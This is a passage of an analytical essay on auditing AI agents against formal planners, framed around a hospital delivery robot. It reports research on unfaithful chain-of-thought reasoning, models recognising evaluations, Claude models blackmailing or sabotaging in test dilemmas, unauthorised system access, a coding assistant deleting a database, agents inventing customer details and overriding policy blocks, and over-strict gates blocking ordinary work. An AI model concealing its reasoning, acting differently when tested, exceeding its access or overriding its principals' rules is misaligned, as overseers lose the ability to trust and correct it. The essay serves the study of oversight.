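Chen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily reliable.

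Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. In 41,832 runs, the hints changed 10,276 answers. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. The hospital should therefore store the traces, not just the explanation the robot gives to staff.

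These percentages are rough, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also depend on the type of hint. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This pattern is useful to an overseer looking for bad intentions, but less so to the hospital's engineer, because a record of successful deliveries looks like a helpful hint, which the model may not acknowledge.

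Some researchers reply that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring without being fully faithful. That seems right for raising an alarm, which requires only some sign of trouble. Tracing an error requires more faithful reasoning, because an engineer who corrects the stated cause won't fix the error if the real cause was different.

Newer models aren't reliably easier to audit. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

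### A program with nothing in it

If a model's reasoning in prose is unreliable, the model could write its reasoning as a program that a computer runs. We could then be certain that the program's steps produced the answer. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2025) investigated whether a model learns to do this. The study used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters, and 1,750 school maths problems. For each problem, the model wrote reasoning in prose and then a program in Prolog, a language of facts and rules. A Prolog engine ran the program to get the answer.

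The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Their basic reward gave points mainly for the right answer, but also for Prolog syntax and the required format. A fuller reward added points for structure and for resembling a reference solution, and deducted points from programs that only stated a number. They called a program structurally valid if it contained at least one fact or rule besides the final one, and at least one arithmetic constraint.

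The most accurate version used the basic reward. It got 89.87% of 375 validation problems right, but only 1.60% of its programs were structurally valid. One problem asked how many of 60 cakes a baker still had to make. The model worked through seven steps in prose, arrived at 10, and wrote this program (after a line that loads a library):

```
solve(C) :-
    C = 10.
```

The Prolog engine executed this program correctly and returned 10, but the program doesn't mention cakes or do any arithmetic. If the model had made a mistake in its prose, the engine would still have run it correctly and returned the wrong number.

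The results depended on both the reward and the instructions. For the results in the table, the model had up to 20 tries per problem and stopped at the first program that returned a number, even if that number was wrong.

| Instructions to the model | Reward | Right answers | Structurally valid programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a fixed code layout | Basic | 89.87% | 1.60% |
| Follow a fixed code layout | Fuller | 83.73% | 89.60% |
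| Same layout, but review the reasoning first | Basic | 88.53% | 1.33% |
| Same layout, but review the reasoning first | Fuller | 87.73% | 91.47% |
| State every number as a named fact | Basic | 66.93% | 94.67% |
| State every number as a named fact | Fuller | 62.40% | 90.40% |

Mellgren and colleagues conclude that auditability reduces accuracy. As an example of the benefit of rewarding structure, they say that the share of valid programs rose from 49.60% to 94.67% with the named-fact instructions. Their results don't support this example, because both figures come from the basic reward, the first with one try and the second with up to 20. With these instructions, the fuller reward slightly lowered the share of valid programs.

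The effect is much clearer with the other instructions. The fuller reward raised the share of valid programs from under 2% to about 90%, while an intermediate reward without points for structure left it at 3.2% or less. Accuracy fell by about six points with the fixed layout, but by under one point when the model also reviewed its reasoning. With only one try, accuracy with the fixed layout fell by 21 points. The trade-off between valid programs and accuracy therefore varies a great deal in size.

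A program can be structurally valid and still do almost none of the reasoning. If the cake program had stated the fact `cakes_needed(60)`, never used it, and then set `{C = 10}`, it would have counted as valid. Even a better program can mislead a reader. One of the study's examples contains the fact `working_days(Walter, 5)`. Prolog treats a capitalised word as a variable, so this line means that everyone works five days a week. The answer is still correct because Walter is the only worker in the problem.

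A formal trace guarantees that the answer follows from the program, but the language model may have made the decision before writing the program. In the hospital, a language model could choose the flooded corridor in its prose and then write a task file that lists no other route. The planner would return the only plan the file allows, and an engineer who traced the plan back to the file would find nothing there to explain why the other routes were missing.

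The experiment tested one small model on school arithmetic, so the percentages probably don't carry over to frontier models. But larger models can behave this way too. DeepSeek-R1, which is over 200 times larger, wrote the program that contained a finished travel itinerary instead of code to search for one.

### Reading the model's internal activity

The engineer could also look for the cause inside the model. While a language model processes text, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent what it is computing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate these numbers into English with two further language models:

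1. The first model receives an activation *a* and writes a description of it.
2. The second model receives only the description and produces an activation *a′*.
3. Training adjusts both models to make *a′* as close to *a* as possible.

If the second model can rebuild the activation from the description, the description must contain much of the same information. But the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a fluent description can be wrong. In the researchers' tests, the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

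Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The model sometimes answered in Russian for no apparent reason, and the tool helped trace this to malformed training data, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June*. This is the nearest equivalent to finding the faulty line in a planner's file, because people can read and repair training data. The tool also found signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. The rate of these signs exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, against a noise level of 4%. In seven of those ten, the model had never written that it suspected a test.

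Lindsey writes that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Anthropic's team has also moved away from trying to explain a network completely, which has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata is more optimistic and thinks people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Henry notes that these figures come from what Cammarata calls "preliminary audits". Even if Cammarata is right, an engineer who knew what every neuron responds to might not know why the robot entered the water.

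Knowing what causes an error also doesn't mean knowing how to fix it. Barez (2026) observes in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that interpretability methods "rarely connect understanding to action". Barez wants experts such as doctors to be able to question a model, get an explanation in their own terms and order a specific correction, but this is still a research agenda.

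### What does retraining correct?

Nobody can add the cool-pack rule to a language model's parameters the way the engineer added it to the planner's file. Developers instead train the model on more examples and then measure what changed.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows that how well training corrects a model's behaviour depends heavily on the examples. In tests built on fictional dilemmas, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged a competing system. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the transcripts also gave the assistant's ethical reasons, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data.

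But training a model on cases similar to those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it removes the symptom that would have revealed the problem while leaving much of the problem in place.

Quite different conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, worked better. They matched the best test result with 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) instead of about 85 million, and the resulting model also did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning.

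This kind of correction has an advantage over editing a rule, because a model that had learned why some medicines must stay cold might have protected the unmarked vaccine, which the cool-pack rule did not. But the engineer would have to test the model to know this, and a 1% failure rate is still weaker than the planner's guarantee that no accepted plan breaks the rule.

The effect of an added example also depends on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different specifications of good behaviour, then gave both the same corrective training. The models ended up with different values. A hospital that moved to a new model could repeat its corrective training and get a different correction, whereas a PDDL precondition keeps its meaning when the hospital changes planners.

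There is good evidence that retraining can work for faults that people have already described well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten such faults, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The best methods also reduced the faults on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. However, all ten faults came with public benchmarks. Nobody has a benchmark for robots that ignore water in hospital corridors, so the engineer would have to build one.

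Lindsey rates ordinary practice less favourably, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes above because those come from the best of many attempts.

A fault can remain in a model after its symptoms disappear. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Developers can also know about a fault for some time without getting rid of it. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents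 partly to two faults, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in reports on earlier models.

### When the model recognises the test

Rerunning old cases is a fair test of a planner because it processes saved and new cases in exactly the same way, but a language model may process them differently.

Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. Henry recounts that it misbehaved in none of them but said in over 80% that it suspected a test. The researchers then weakened the patterns of internal activity they associated with this suspicion. Weakening some of these patterns raised misbehaviour to 8 or 9%, though in most versions of the experiment it stayed between 0 and 5%. Random changes to the model's activity had no such effect.

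Even the worst of these rates was no higher than the previous model's (about 11%), and Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. But the score of zero still overstated how well the model would behave when it didn't suspect a test. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in its tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those dilemmas.

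If the hospital's engineer replays the flood in a simulator and the corrected model takes the east wing every time, that is some evidence that the correction worked. The evidence would be stronger if the engineer also varied the corridor, the cargo and the camera angle, and then monitored the robot on real deliveries.

### How wide is the gap?

A planner's errors are still much easier to audit than a language model's, but how much easier depends on the error. The difference is greatest when the planner's file contains a false fact or an overly permissive rule. One engineer can find the line, change it and know which plans the change rules out. Nobody can do that for a language model, even with access to all its parameters.

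The gap between the planner and the language model is narrower for omissions, because neither a validator nor a tool for reading activations would help someone who hadn't thought to ask about temperature. Once someone notices the omission, an engineer can correct the planner with certainty, but the correction covers only what the engineer writes down. Retraining the language model may cover more or less than that, and engineers would have to measure which. The gap nearly disappears when a language model writes the planner's specification, because it is then hard to audit how the model produced it.

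It also matters who does the audit. Anthropic can read Claude's activations, search its training data and retrain it. A hospital that rents a closed model can do none of this. It can change the model's written instructions, which are as easy to read as a planner's rules, but the model can fail to follow them, as Replit's coding assistant did when it deleted the database. A3 is therefore still close to the truth for the hospital, but it is becoming too pessimistic for the developer. Even so, developers still have to test a corrected model to find out what the correction changed, while a planner's engineer can work out much of this before the robot moves.

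## What happens when fixed rules can veto a language model?

A hospital can let a language model decide where its robot goes and add a few fixed rules that block particular actions, rather than giving either the model or a planner full control. The model can then respond to a flood that nobody wrote a rule for, while an engineer can still read and correct the rules about medicine.

### How a gate works

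Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function of the proposed action, its details and the current records:

g(action, details, records) → allow or reject

A gate for the cool-pack rule would work like this:

1. The language model proposes picking up the antibiotics.
2. Before the robot moves, a program passes this proposal to the gate.
3. The gate looks up whether the antibiotics need cold and whether anyone has recorded a cool pack.
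4. If the medicine needs cold and has no cool pack, the gate blocks the action. Otherwise the robot goes ahead.
5. After a block, the model receives the reason and can propose something else, such as asking the pharmacist for a cool pack.

The gate doesn't change any records, and it always gives the same answer to the same proposal and records.

A gate is much simpler than a planner. It has no goal and doesn't search, so it can't check whether a series of permitted actions will get the antibiotics to ward B. It resembles a single precondition from the planner's file. Much of the case for auditability still applies, because an engineer can read the rule, rerun the decision and correct it. But the gate shares the planner's main weakness, which is that it relies on the records. If they list a cool pack that has already thawed, the gate will let the medicine through.

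However, an omission does less damage in a gate than in a planner. A planner that has no information about the flood sends the robot into the water, but if no gate covers floods, the decision stays with the model, which may detect the water on its own.

### Four gates for an airline

Reddy and colleagues tested gates on the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The agent receives the airline's policy in writing, but the booking tools don't enforce it. If the agent requests a cancellation that the policy forbids, the tool carries it out and reports success. With GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, 78% of failures were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong but no tool had returned an error.

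Adding four gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat of the test with three times as many runs produced almost the same gain. Of the 31 additional successful runs in the original test, 25 came from tasks on which a gate had blocked something. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test, and the margin of error around the gain extends almost to zero.

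A veto can help an agent finish more tasks because a forbidden change usually ruins the task on this benchmark, so blocking it gives the agent another chance. The reason given with each block may also help, but the experiment didn't separate the two effects. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With the gates, the agents handled this correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most one in 16 without them, because the gate checks the booking record rather than the customer's story.

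The researchers then compared every blocked action with the benchmark's correct solution:

| What the gate blocks | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellations that the policy forbids | 161 | 161 |
| Changes to a record that the agent hasn't read | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage changes that break the rules | 42 | 2 |
| Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The baggage gate was right only 5% of the time, a problem that was not visible in the overall success rate, which had gone up. Because each block identifies the gate responsible, the audit could trace 40 wrong decisions to one short function. This is good evidence for A2, the premise that people can find and correct errors in written rules, although Reddy and colleagues kept the baggage gate in their set of four and did not report a repaired version.

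Such an audit would be harder in a hospital. The benchmark came with correct solutions, but a pharmacist would have to judge each blocked delivery. The audit also covered only blocked actions, so it would miss anything the gate wrongly allowed.

Gates add little when the tools already enforce the policy. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, a forbidden request returns an error even without a gate. Adding gates there lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference within the margin of error, and most of the drop came from a bug that blocked corrected requests.

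### From a policy document to ten rules

Having a language model write the gates is an obvious shortcut. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) gave the airline's policy to a model with 26 billion parameters, which read it five times and proposed 79 rules. Ordinary programs then merged 42 duplicates from the repeated readings and rejected 27 other rules, mostly because they could never have worked, which left ten.

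The retail policy tells agents to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two tools for identifying customers, so no conversation could have got past it. A programmed check caught the mistake by comparing the tools a rule blocks with the tools that can satisfy it. When Yu and colleagues switched off all such checks in a separate test, eight of the 14 resulting airline rules could not function.

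A rule can also work as written and still be wrong. While developing the system, the researchers compiled a telephone company's instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule forbade payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. The rule passed the structural checks, but the researchers found the error by replaying old conversations from an agent without a gate. In the successful conversations, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

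The finished rules greatly reduced violations. To measure this, Yu and colleagues used a separate set of hand-written rules and counted how many of the agent's changes to the database broke the policy:

| Tasks | Violations without gate | Violations with gate | Successful runs without gate | Successful runs with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% | 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

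The violation rates without the gate depend on how one reads the policy, which requires the customer's explicit "yes" before a change. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, those rates fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, though the gate still lowers both considerably. With the gate, the airline agent made only a third as many changes but completed at least as many tasks, so its low violation rate didn't come from giving up on tasks. Just over half of the remaining retail violations were of two policy clauses that the compiled rules had left out.

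One of the ten airline rules was wrong. The policy says that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" but lets customers upgrade their cabin on those flights. The rule blocked both and refused at least four legitimate upgrades. Comparing the compiled rules with the hand-written ones didn't reveal the error, because two sets of rules can agree perfectly when they share a misreading. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake and matched all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals on the airline tasks. The error came to light only when a language model and then the researchers reread individual conversations.

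### The cost to ordinary work

A gate also blocks some useful work, and how much depends on the job. Yu and colleagues wrote short security policies for four kinds of assistant, mainly to stop them from following instructions hidden in documents. The central rule let an assistant send things only to recipients that the user had named, with an exception for payments to people the user had paid before. On ordinary tasks with no hidden instructions, the gates had these effects:

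| Assistant's work | Tasks completed without gate | Tasks completed with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Email, calendar and files | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Team chat | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The losses for travel and banking are within the margin of error, but the 76-point loss for team chat is not. People using a chat assistant often ask it to act on something it must first find, such as an article that a colleague posted. The gate blocks the assistant from opening the article because the user didn't provide its address. In banking, the same rule blocked a legitimate bill payment because the account number appeared only on the bill.

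Medical records may be even harder. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had language models translate an 88-rule policy for medical-records agents into Cedar, a formal language for permissions. They then replayed recorded runs of ordinary tasks against the rules, which blocked 94% to 100% of the runs where the agent tried to write to a record. Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence that the rules cover much of the policy. That may well be true, but they did not measure how much useful work the rules would have prevented, and a hospital could hardly use an agent that almost never updates a record. They also warn from field testing that developers respond to overly strict rules by switching off the protection entirely.

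### Using a language model as the checker

Another option is to have a second language model check each action. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) built a verifier that reads the whole conversation, the policy and a checklist. Before each change to the database, it marks every requirement as met or not met, then allows or blocks the action and tells the agent what to do next. They compared it with ToolGuard, which checks actions with fixed code, on the same 50 airline tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed in all four attempts.

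| Agent | No checker | Fixed code | Language-model verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The fixed code made the strongest agent considerably worse. Kang and colleagues attribute this to missing information. By their count, 29 of the airline's 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on what the agent has already looked up. For example, a booking is allowed only if the customer has just said yes, but the booking request is the same either way. A checker given only the request must get one of the two cases wrong. They confirmed that the conversation matters by hiding it from a version of their own verifier, after which none of the 104 runs that required a database change succeeded.

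This is an argument for giving the checker more information, but not necessarily for making it a language model. The gate in *NOMOS* records whether the customer has said yes, and it did about as well as a language model with access to the conversation. Yu and colleagues built their own version of the PolicyGuard verifier and ran it on the same airline tasks. The success rate was 47.2% with the verifier and 47.6% with the gate. The verifier made each run take 74% longer, while the gate took a few microseconds per decision. When a smaller model did the verifying, only 16% of tasks were completed in all five attempts, compared with 32% for the gate.

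A language-model verifier is also harder to audit, because its errors come from learned parameters. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 give a second opinion on 160 database changes. It disagreed with the hand-written rules in 77 cases, and the records showed that it had the facts wrong in 30 of them. For example, it ruled that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) considered using a language model to check plans for countering cyberattacks. They chose fixed rules instead, partly because a language-model judge would have added another unpredictable decision to audit.

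*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known evidence against runtime checks. It tested two small open models on airline and retail tasks, with and without a verifier. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents successfully completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. Checking also doubled or nearly tripled the amount of text the models had to process.

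The verifier was itself a language model, the same one that planned and acted, so these results don't show that fixed gates fail. The verifier also didn't cause the low rate of safe success, which was 0% to 2.6% without it and 0% to 5.3% with it. The 94% figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. In the retail tasks where it was measured, about a fifth of runs succeeded while breaking a rule. The system let an action through after three rejections, but this happened in only 28 runs in the whole study, so the verifier must have approved most of the violations.

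Many of those violations involved invented customer details. In one case, when a customer wouldn't identify themselves, an agent without a verifier tried the name John Doe and the postcode 12345, and the system let it in. Sah and colleagues recommend a gate, in this case a fixed check that every identifier has appeared in earlier results. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and noted that the verifier-tax finding rests on this single study and needs replication.

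Blocking a bad action doesn't produce a good one, and that probably does apply to gates. In one of the airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues used, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted alternative in five attempts.

### Which rules can a machine decide?

Gates suit only some rules. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *StateGate*, propose four questions for deciding whether to move a written instruction into code:

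- Can a program determine whether the instruction has been followed?
- Is there a lasting record that proves it?
- Is there a definite point in the process at which to check?
- Does the coded rule preserve the instruction's whole meaning?

If any answer is no, the instruction stays in the text that the language model reads. "Medicines that need cold must travel in a cool pack" passes if pharmacists record the packing. "Don't disturb patients unnecessarily" fails the first question. "Make sure the corridor is safe" fails the second, unless the hospital has sensors for everything that could make a corridor unsafe.

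Gates tend to block too much when people hard-code a rule that needs judgement. *POLAR* (2026) reports 1,745 blocks by another system of gates. Retail tasks had the largest share because the gates blocked too many returns and exchanges, where the right action depends mostly on what the customer wants.

Code and a model can also share the checking. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), code checks the records, a model judges what people have said in the conversation, and some policies add a checklist for handing the case over. All eight agents tested on telephone-company tasks did better with this arrangement.

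This division of authority settles much of the dispute over whether a planner or a language model should have the final say. Few people would object to a fixed rule that stops a robot from carrying unrefrigerated vaccines, or insist that a planner decide when a patient needs quiet. But someone must still judge in advance which rules will never need an exception, and that judgment can be wrong. For example, the rule that barred robots from the east wing would have passed all four questions while the builders were there.

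### When the check itself fails

A gate may be unable to reach a decision, for instance because the pharmacy's database is offline. A fail-open gate then allows the action, and a fail-closed gate blocks it.

Reddy and colleagues chose fail-open gates: if a gate hits an error, their system records it and lets the action proceed, so that a bug cannot stop legitimate work. Mondl and colleagues put safety ahead of availability and block every action if the policy engine fails. In *POLAR*, a fail-closed rule for actions that affect the outside world accounted for 48% of all blocks. Nobody labelled those blocks as harmful or harmless, so the figure shows how much such a default can interfere, but not how much harm it prevents.

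As in a planner's file, the wording of a rule can determine what happens when a fact is missing. For rules about confirmation and permission, the compiler that Yu and colleagues built favors wording that blocks the action when a fact is missing.

Neither default is right for every delivery. If the database goes down, a fail-closed gate could delay antibiotics for a patient with sepsis, and a fail-open gate could let a spoiled vaccine through unnoticed. A hospital could choose the default separately for each rule and have any gate that fails open alert the pharmacy to the error.

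### A fallback that engineers trust

Blocking an action still leaves the robot with nothing to do. Control engineers have an older design that avoids this problem, the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test complex new controllers safely on critical systems. It has three parts:

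- a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe,
- a simple controller that can bring the system out of danger, and
- a monitor that decides which of them is in charge.

The monitor switches to the simple controller as the system approaches the limits of safe operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design for machines that use large AI models, because testing before deployment can't cover everything such a model will do.

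*GURU* applies this design to engineering work. AI agents do the work, a validated solver or similar algorithm is the fallback, and a set of rules determines which one is used. In the hospital, the language model would normally be in control, and the formal planner would take over only when a rule was about to be broken.

Fixed rules can also block actions that would have been safe. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that the untrusted controller gets only as much freedom as engineers can certify for the safe one. If engineers can prove that the robot will stop in time only below walking pace, the monitor must intervene at walking pace, even if the model could safely go faster.

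Simplex works best when engineers can define danger in physical terms such as speed and distance. In a hospital, a planner may not be a safe fallback. If the planner's file still lists the flooded corridor as open, the monitor could switch control from a model that had detected the water to a planner that would choose a route through the flood.

### Who may override the gate?

Suppose the corridor is flooded and the builders have left the east wing, but nobody has deleted the rule against entering it. The camera feed shows that the wing is empty, so the language model proposes going that way. The gate blocks the proposal. The hospital needs to decide in advance who, if anyone, may override the rule.

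| Who may override | If the builders have left | If the builders are still there |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The antibiotics are late | The robot stays out of the building site |
| The language model | The antibiotics arrive | The robot may enter the building site |
| A pharmacist | The antibiotics arrive once someone answers | The robot stays out if the pharmacist knows about the builders |

If the model can override the gate, the veto becomes advice, which can evidently prevent many errors but not all. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-235B on 50 tasks, each run twice. Without any check, the agent made 26 forbidden changes and succeeded in 39% of runs. In another version, the agent received a notice when it proposed a forbidden change, but could go ahead by trying again. It overrode eight of the 30 notices it received, so forbidden changes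 fell to eight, and success rose to 49%. Showing the agent the state of the task worked at least as well, with four forbidden changes and 52% success.

Whether it should have ignored them is less clear, because a rule that seems not to fit may be correct. In an older version of the same benchmark, a gate refused a cancellation that the official solution required, but the solution was wrong because the reservation didn't qualify for cancellation on any ground. With the cabin upgrades, the gate was wrong. In either conversation, an agent would see a rule blocking an action that looks right.

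Passing blocked actions to a person could take up a lot of that person's time. A gate blocked something in 83 of the 250 runs with GPT-4o-mini. The compiled airline rules refused 226 actions in 250 runs. Many of those blocks needed no human decision, because the agent only had to ask the customer for confirmation. Agents don't always do so. In one case that Yu and colleagues describe, a booking failed because of a formatting error and the agent tried again. The gate blocked the second attempt because the customer's "yes" had applied only to the first. The agent could have asked again, but it cited a "system restriction" and transferred the customer to a human.

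It would take less of a pharmacist's time to call them only when the model still objects after seeing the reason for a block. This requires the model to object in the right cases and the pharmacist to have a way to find out whether the builders have left. How well people use a right to override fixed rules is a separate question with its own evidence.

The hospital could also use each gate's record to decide whether to allow overrides. It could reasonably forbid them for a gate that had been right 161 times out of 161 and allow them for one that had been wrong 40 times out of 42. But a record covers only situations that have already come up. The east-wing rule would have had a perfect record until the day the builders left. On that day, someone who accepts A4 would keep the veto, let the delivery wait and have an engineer correct the rule, while someone who accepts R4 would want the antibiotics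 to go through the east wing immediately.

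## Which kind of error costs overseers more?

Premise A4 is that correctable errors do less harm over time, and premise R4 is that the harm done before an audit matters more. Each may be true of only some systems.

A planner typically repeats the same error until somebody corrects it. Without the rule about cold, the robot spoils every vaccine that travels unpacked until somebody finds the gap, and then one edit fixes the problem. A language model's errors are usually more scattered. It might take a box to the wrong ward on Monday and invent a reason for a delay on Thursday, and an engineer would find no single line that caused both errors.

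### Five measures

Overseers can compare the two patterns on five measures:

| Measure | Repeated error with one findable cause | Scattered errors with no single cause |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Can be high, because it affects every case of one type | Can be low overall, but never reaches zero |
| Harm per case | Similar each time | Varies, so a severe case can turn up among mild ones |
| Cases before detection | Few if someone looks for a pattern, otherwise all of them | Staff notice single cases but may take each for bad luck |
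| Whether the correction lasts | Usually, for the cases that the new rule covers | Partly, and only tests can show how far |
| Whether the harm can be undone | Depends on the harm, but staff can list the affected cases | Depends on the harm, and staff must first find the affected cases |

As the last row shows, the planner's mistakes are easier to find. Once the hospital knows about the missing rule, it can search its records for every medicine that needed to stay cold and travelled without a cool pack, then call the patients. To find the model's scattered mistakes, the hospital might have to recheck every delivery.

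### A hundred thousand deliveries

An example with invented numbers shows how the measures interact. A robot makes 100,000 deliveries. If the planner decides, a fault in its specification affects 1% of them until an engineer permanently fixes it, after *m* harmful deliveries. If the language model decides, it errs in 0.1% of them, causing 100 harmful deliveries.

If every harmful delivery is equally bad, and the specification has *k* separate faults that each take *m* harmful deliveries to find, the planner does better when *k* × *m* is below 100.

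| Faults in the specification | Harmful deliveries with the planner | Harmful deliveries with the model |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed after 20 cases | 20 | 100 |
| Five, each fixed after 20 cases | 100 | 100 |
| One, fixed after 300 cases | 300 | 100 |
| One that nobody ever notices | 1,000 | 100 |

If the 100,000 deliveries take a year, the fault harms about 19 a week, so staff have a little over five weeks to find and fix it before the planner falls behind.

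They also have to be fairly sure of finding it. Suppose a fault causes 20 harmful deliveries if somebody notices it and 1,000 if nobody ever does. If the chance that it is never noticed is *u*, the expected number is 20 × (1 − *u*) + 1,000 × *u*, which passes 100 once *u* is above about 8%. A planner whose faults are quick to fix can still cause more harmful deliveries than the model if one fault in ten stays hidden.

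A longer period favours the planner. Over a million deliveries the model would make 1,000 errors, while a fault that an engineer has fixed for good still costs only *m*. A4 is therefore right to include the words "over time", but it assumes that the specification stays the same, and a hospital keeps adding medicines, wards and doors. If new faults appear in proportion to deliveries, *k* grows too, and a longer period doesn't help the planner.

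### Changing the assumptions

The example treats all harm as equal, but one death may matter more than a thousand late boxes. If one harmful delivery in 1,000 kills a patient, regardless of which component caused the delivery, the chance of at least one death is 2% after 20 harmful deliveries, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. The planner still does better whenever *m* is below 100.

That changes when the two kinds of error differ in severity. A fault that leaves boxes at the wrong desk causes the same minor harm a thousand times, whereas a hundred unrelated errors are more likely to include a lethal one. But if the planner's fault is lethal, such as a missing rule about allergies, then even *m* = 1 is too many. R4 is strongest in this case, because the engineer's correction may come too late for the first patient even if it lasts for decades.

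The example also assumes that nobody improves the model. If retraining after the first 20,000 deliveries halved its error rate, the total would fall from 100 to 60, and the planner would have to stay below 60. If retraining halved the rate again after every further 20,000, the total would be about 39. That is probably generous, since corrections to a model often work only in narrow contexts. Corrections to fixed rules aren't perfect either. The checks added to Wu's assistant would have largely prevented a recurrence in 87% of cases.

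The assumption that the model's errors are scattered may be the weakest of the three. Every copy of a model has the same learned parameters, so a situation that misleads one robot can mislead all of them. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the model has a blind spot affecting 1% of deliveries, and it otherwise makes no errors, it still makes 100 errors on average, but the hospital gets either none or 1,000. The model's error is then much like the planner's, except that an engineer can't find the line that causes it. Staff may notice the cluster sooner than scattered errors, though, and can then stop using the model for that kind of delivery.

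*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures how scattered a model's errors are by splitting them into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. It calls variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". In the flooded corridor, each run could be scored 1 if the robot enters the water and 0 if it doesn't. If it enters in 30 of 100 runs, the average squared error is 0.30. Bias accounts for 0.3² = 0.09 of this and variance for the other 0.21, so the error-incoherence is 70%. If the robot enters the water every time, the error-incoherence is 0%, as it always is for a deterministic planner.

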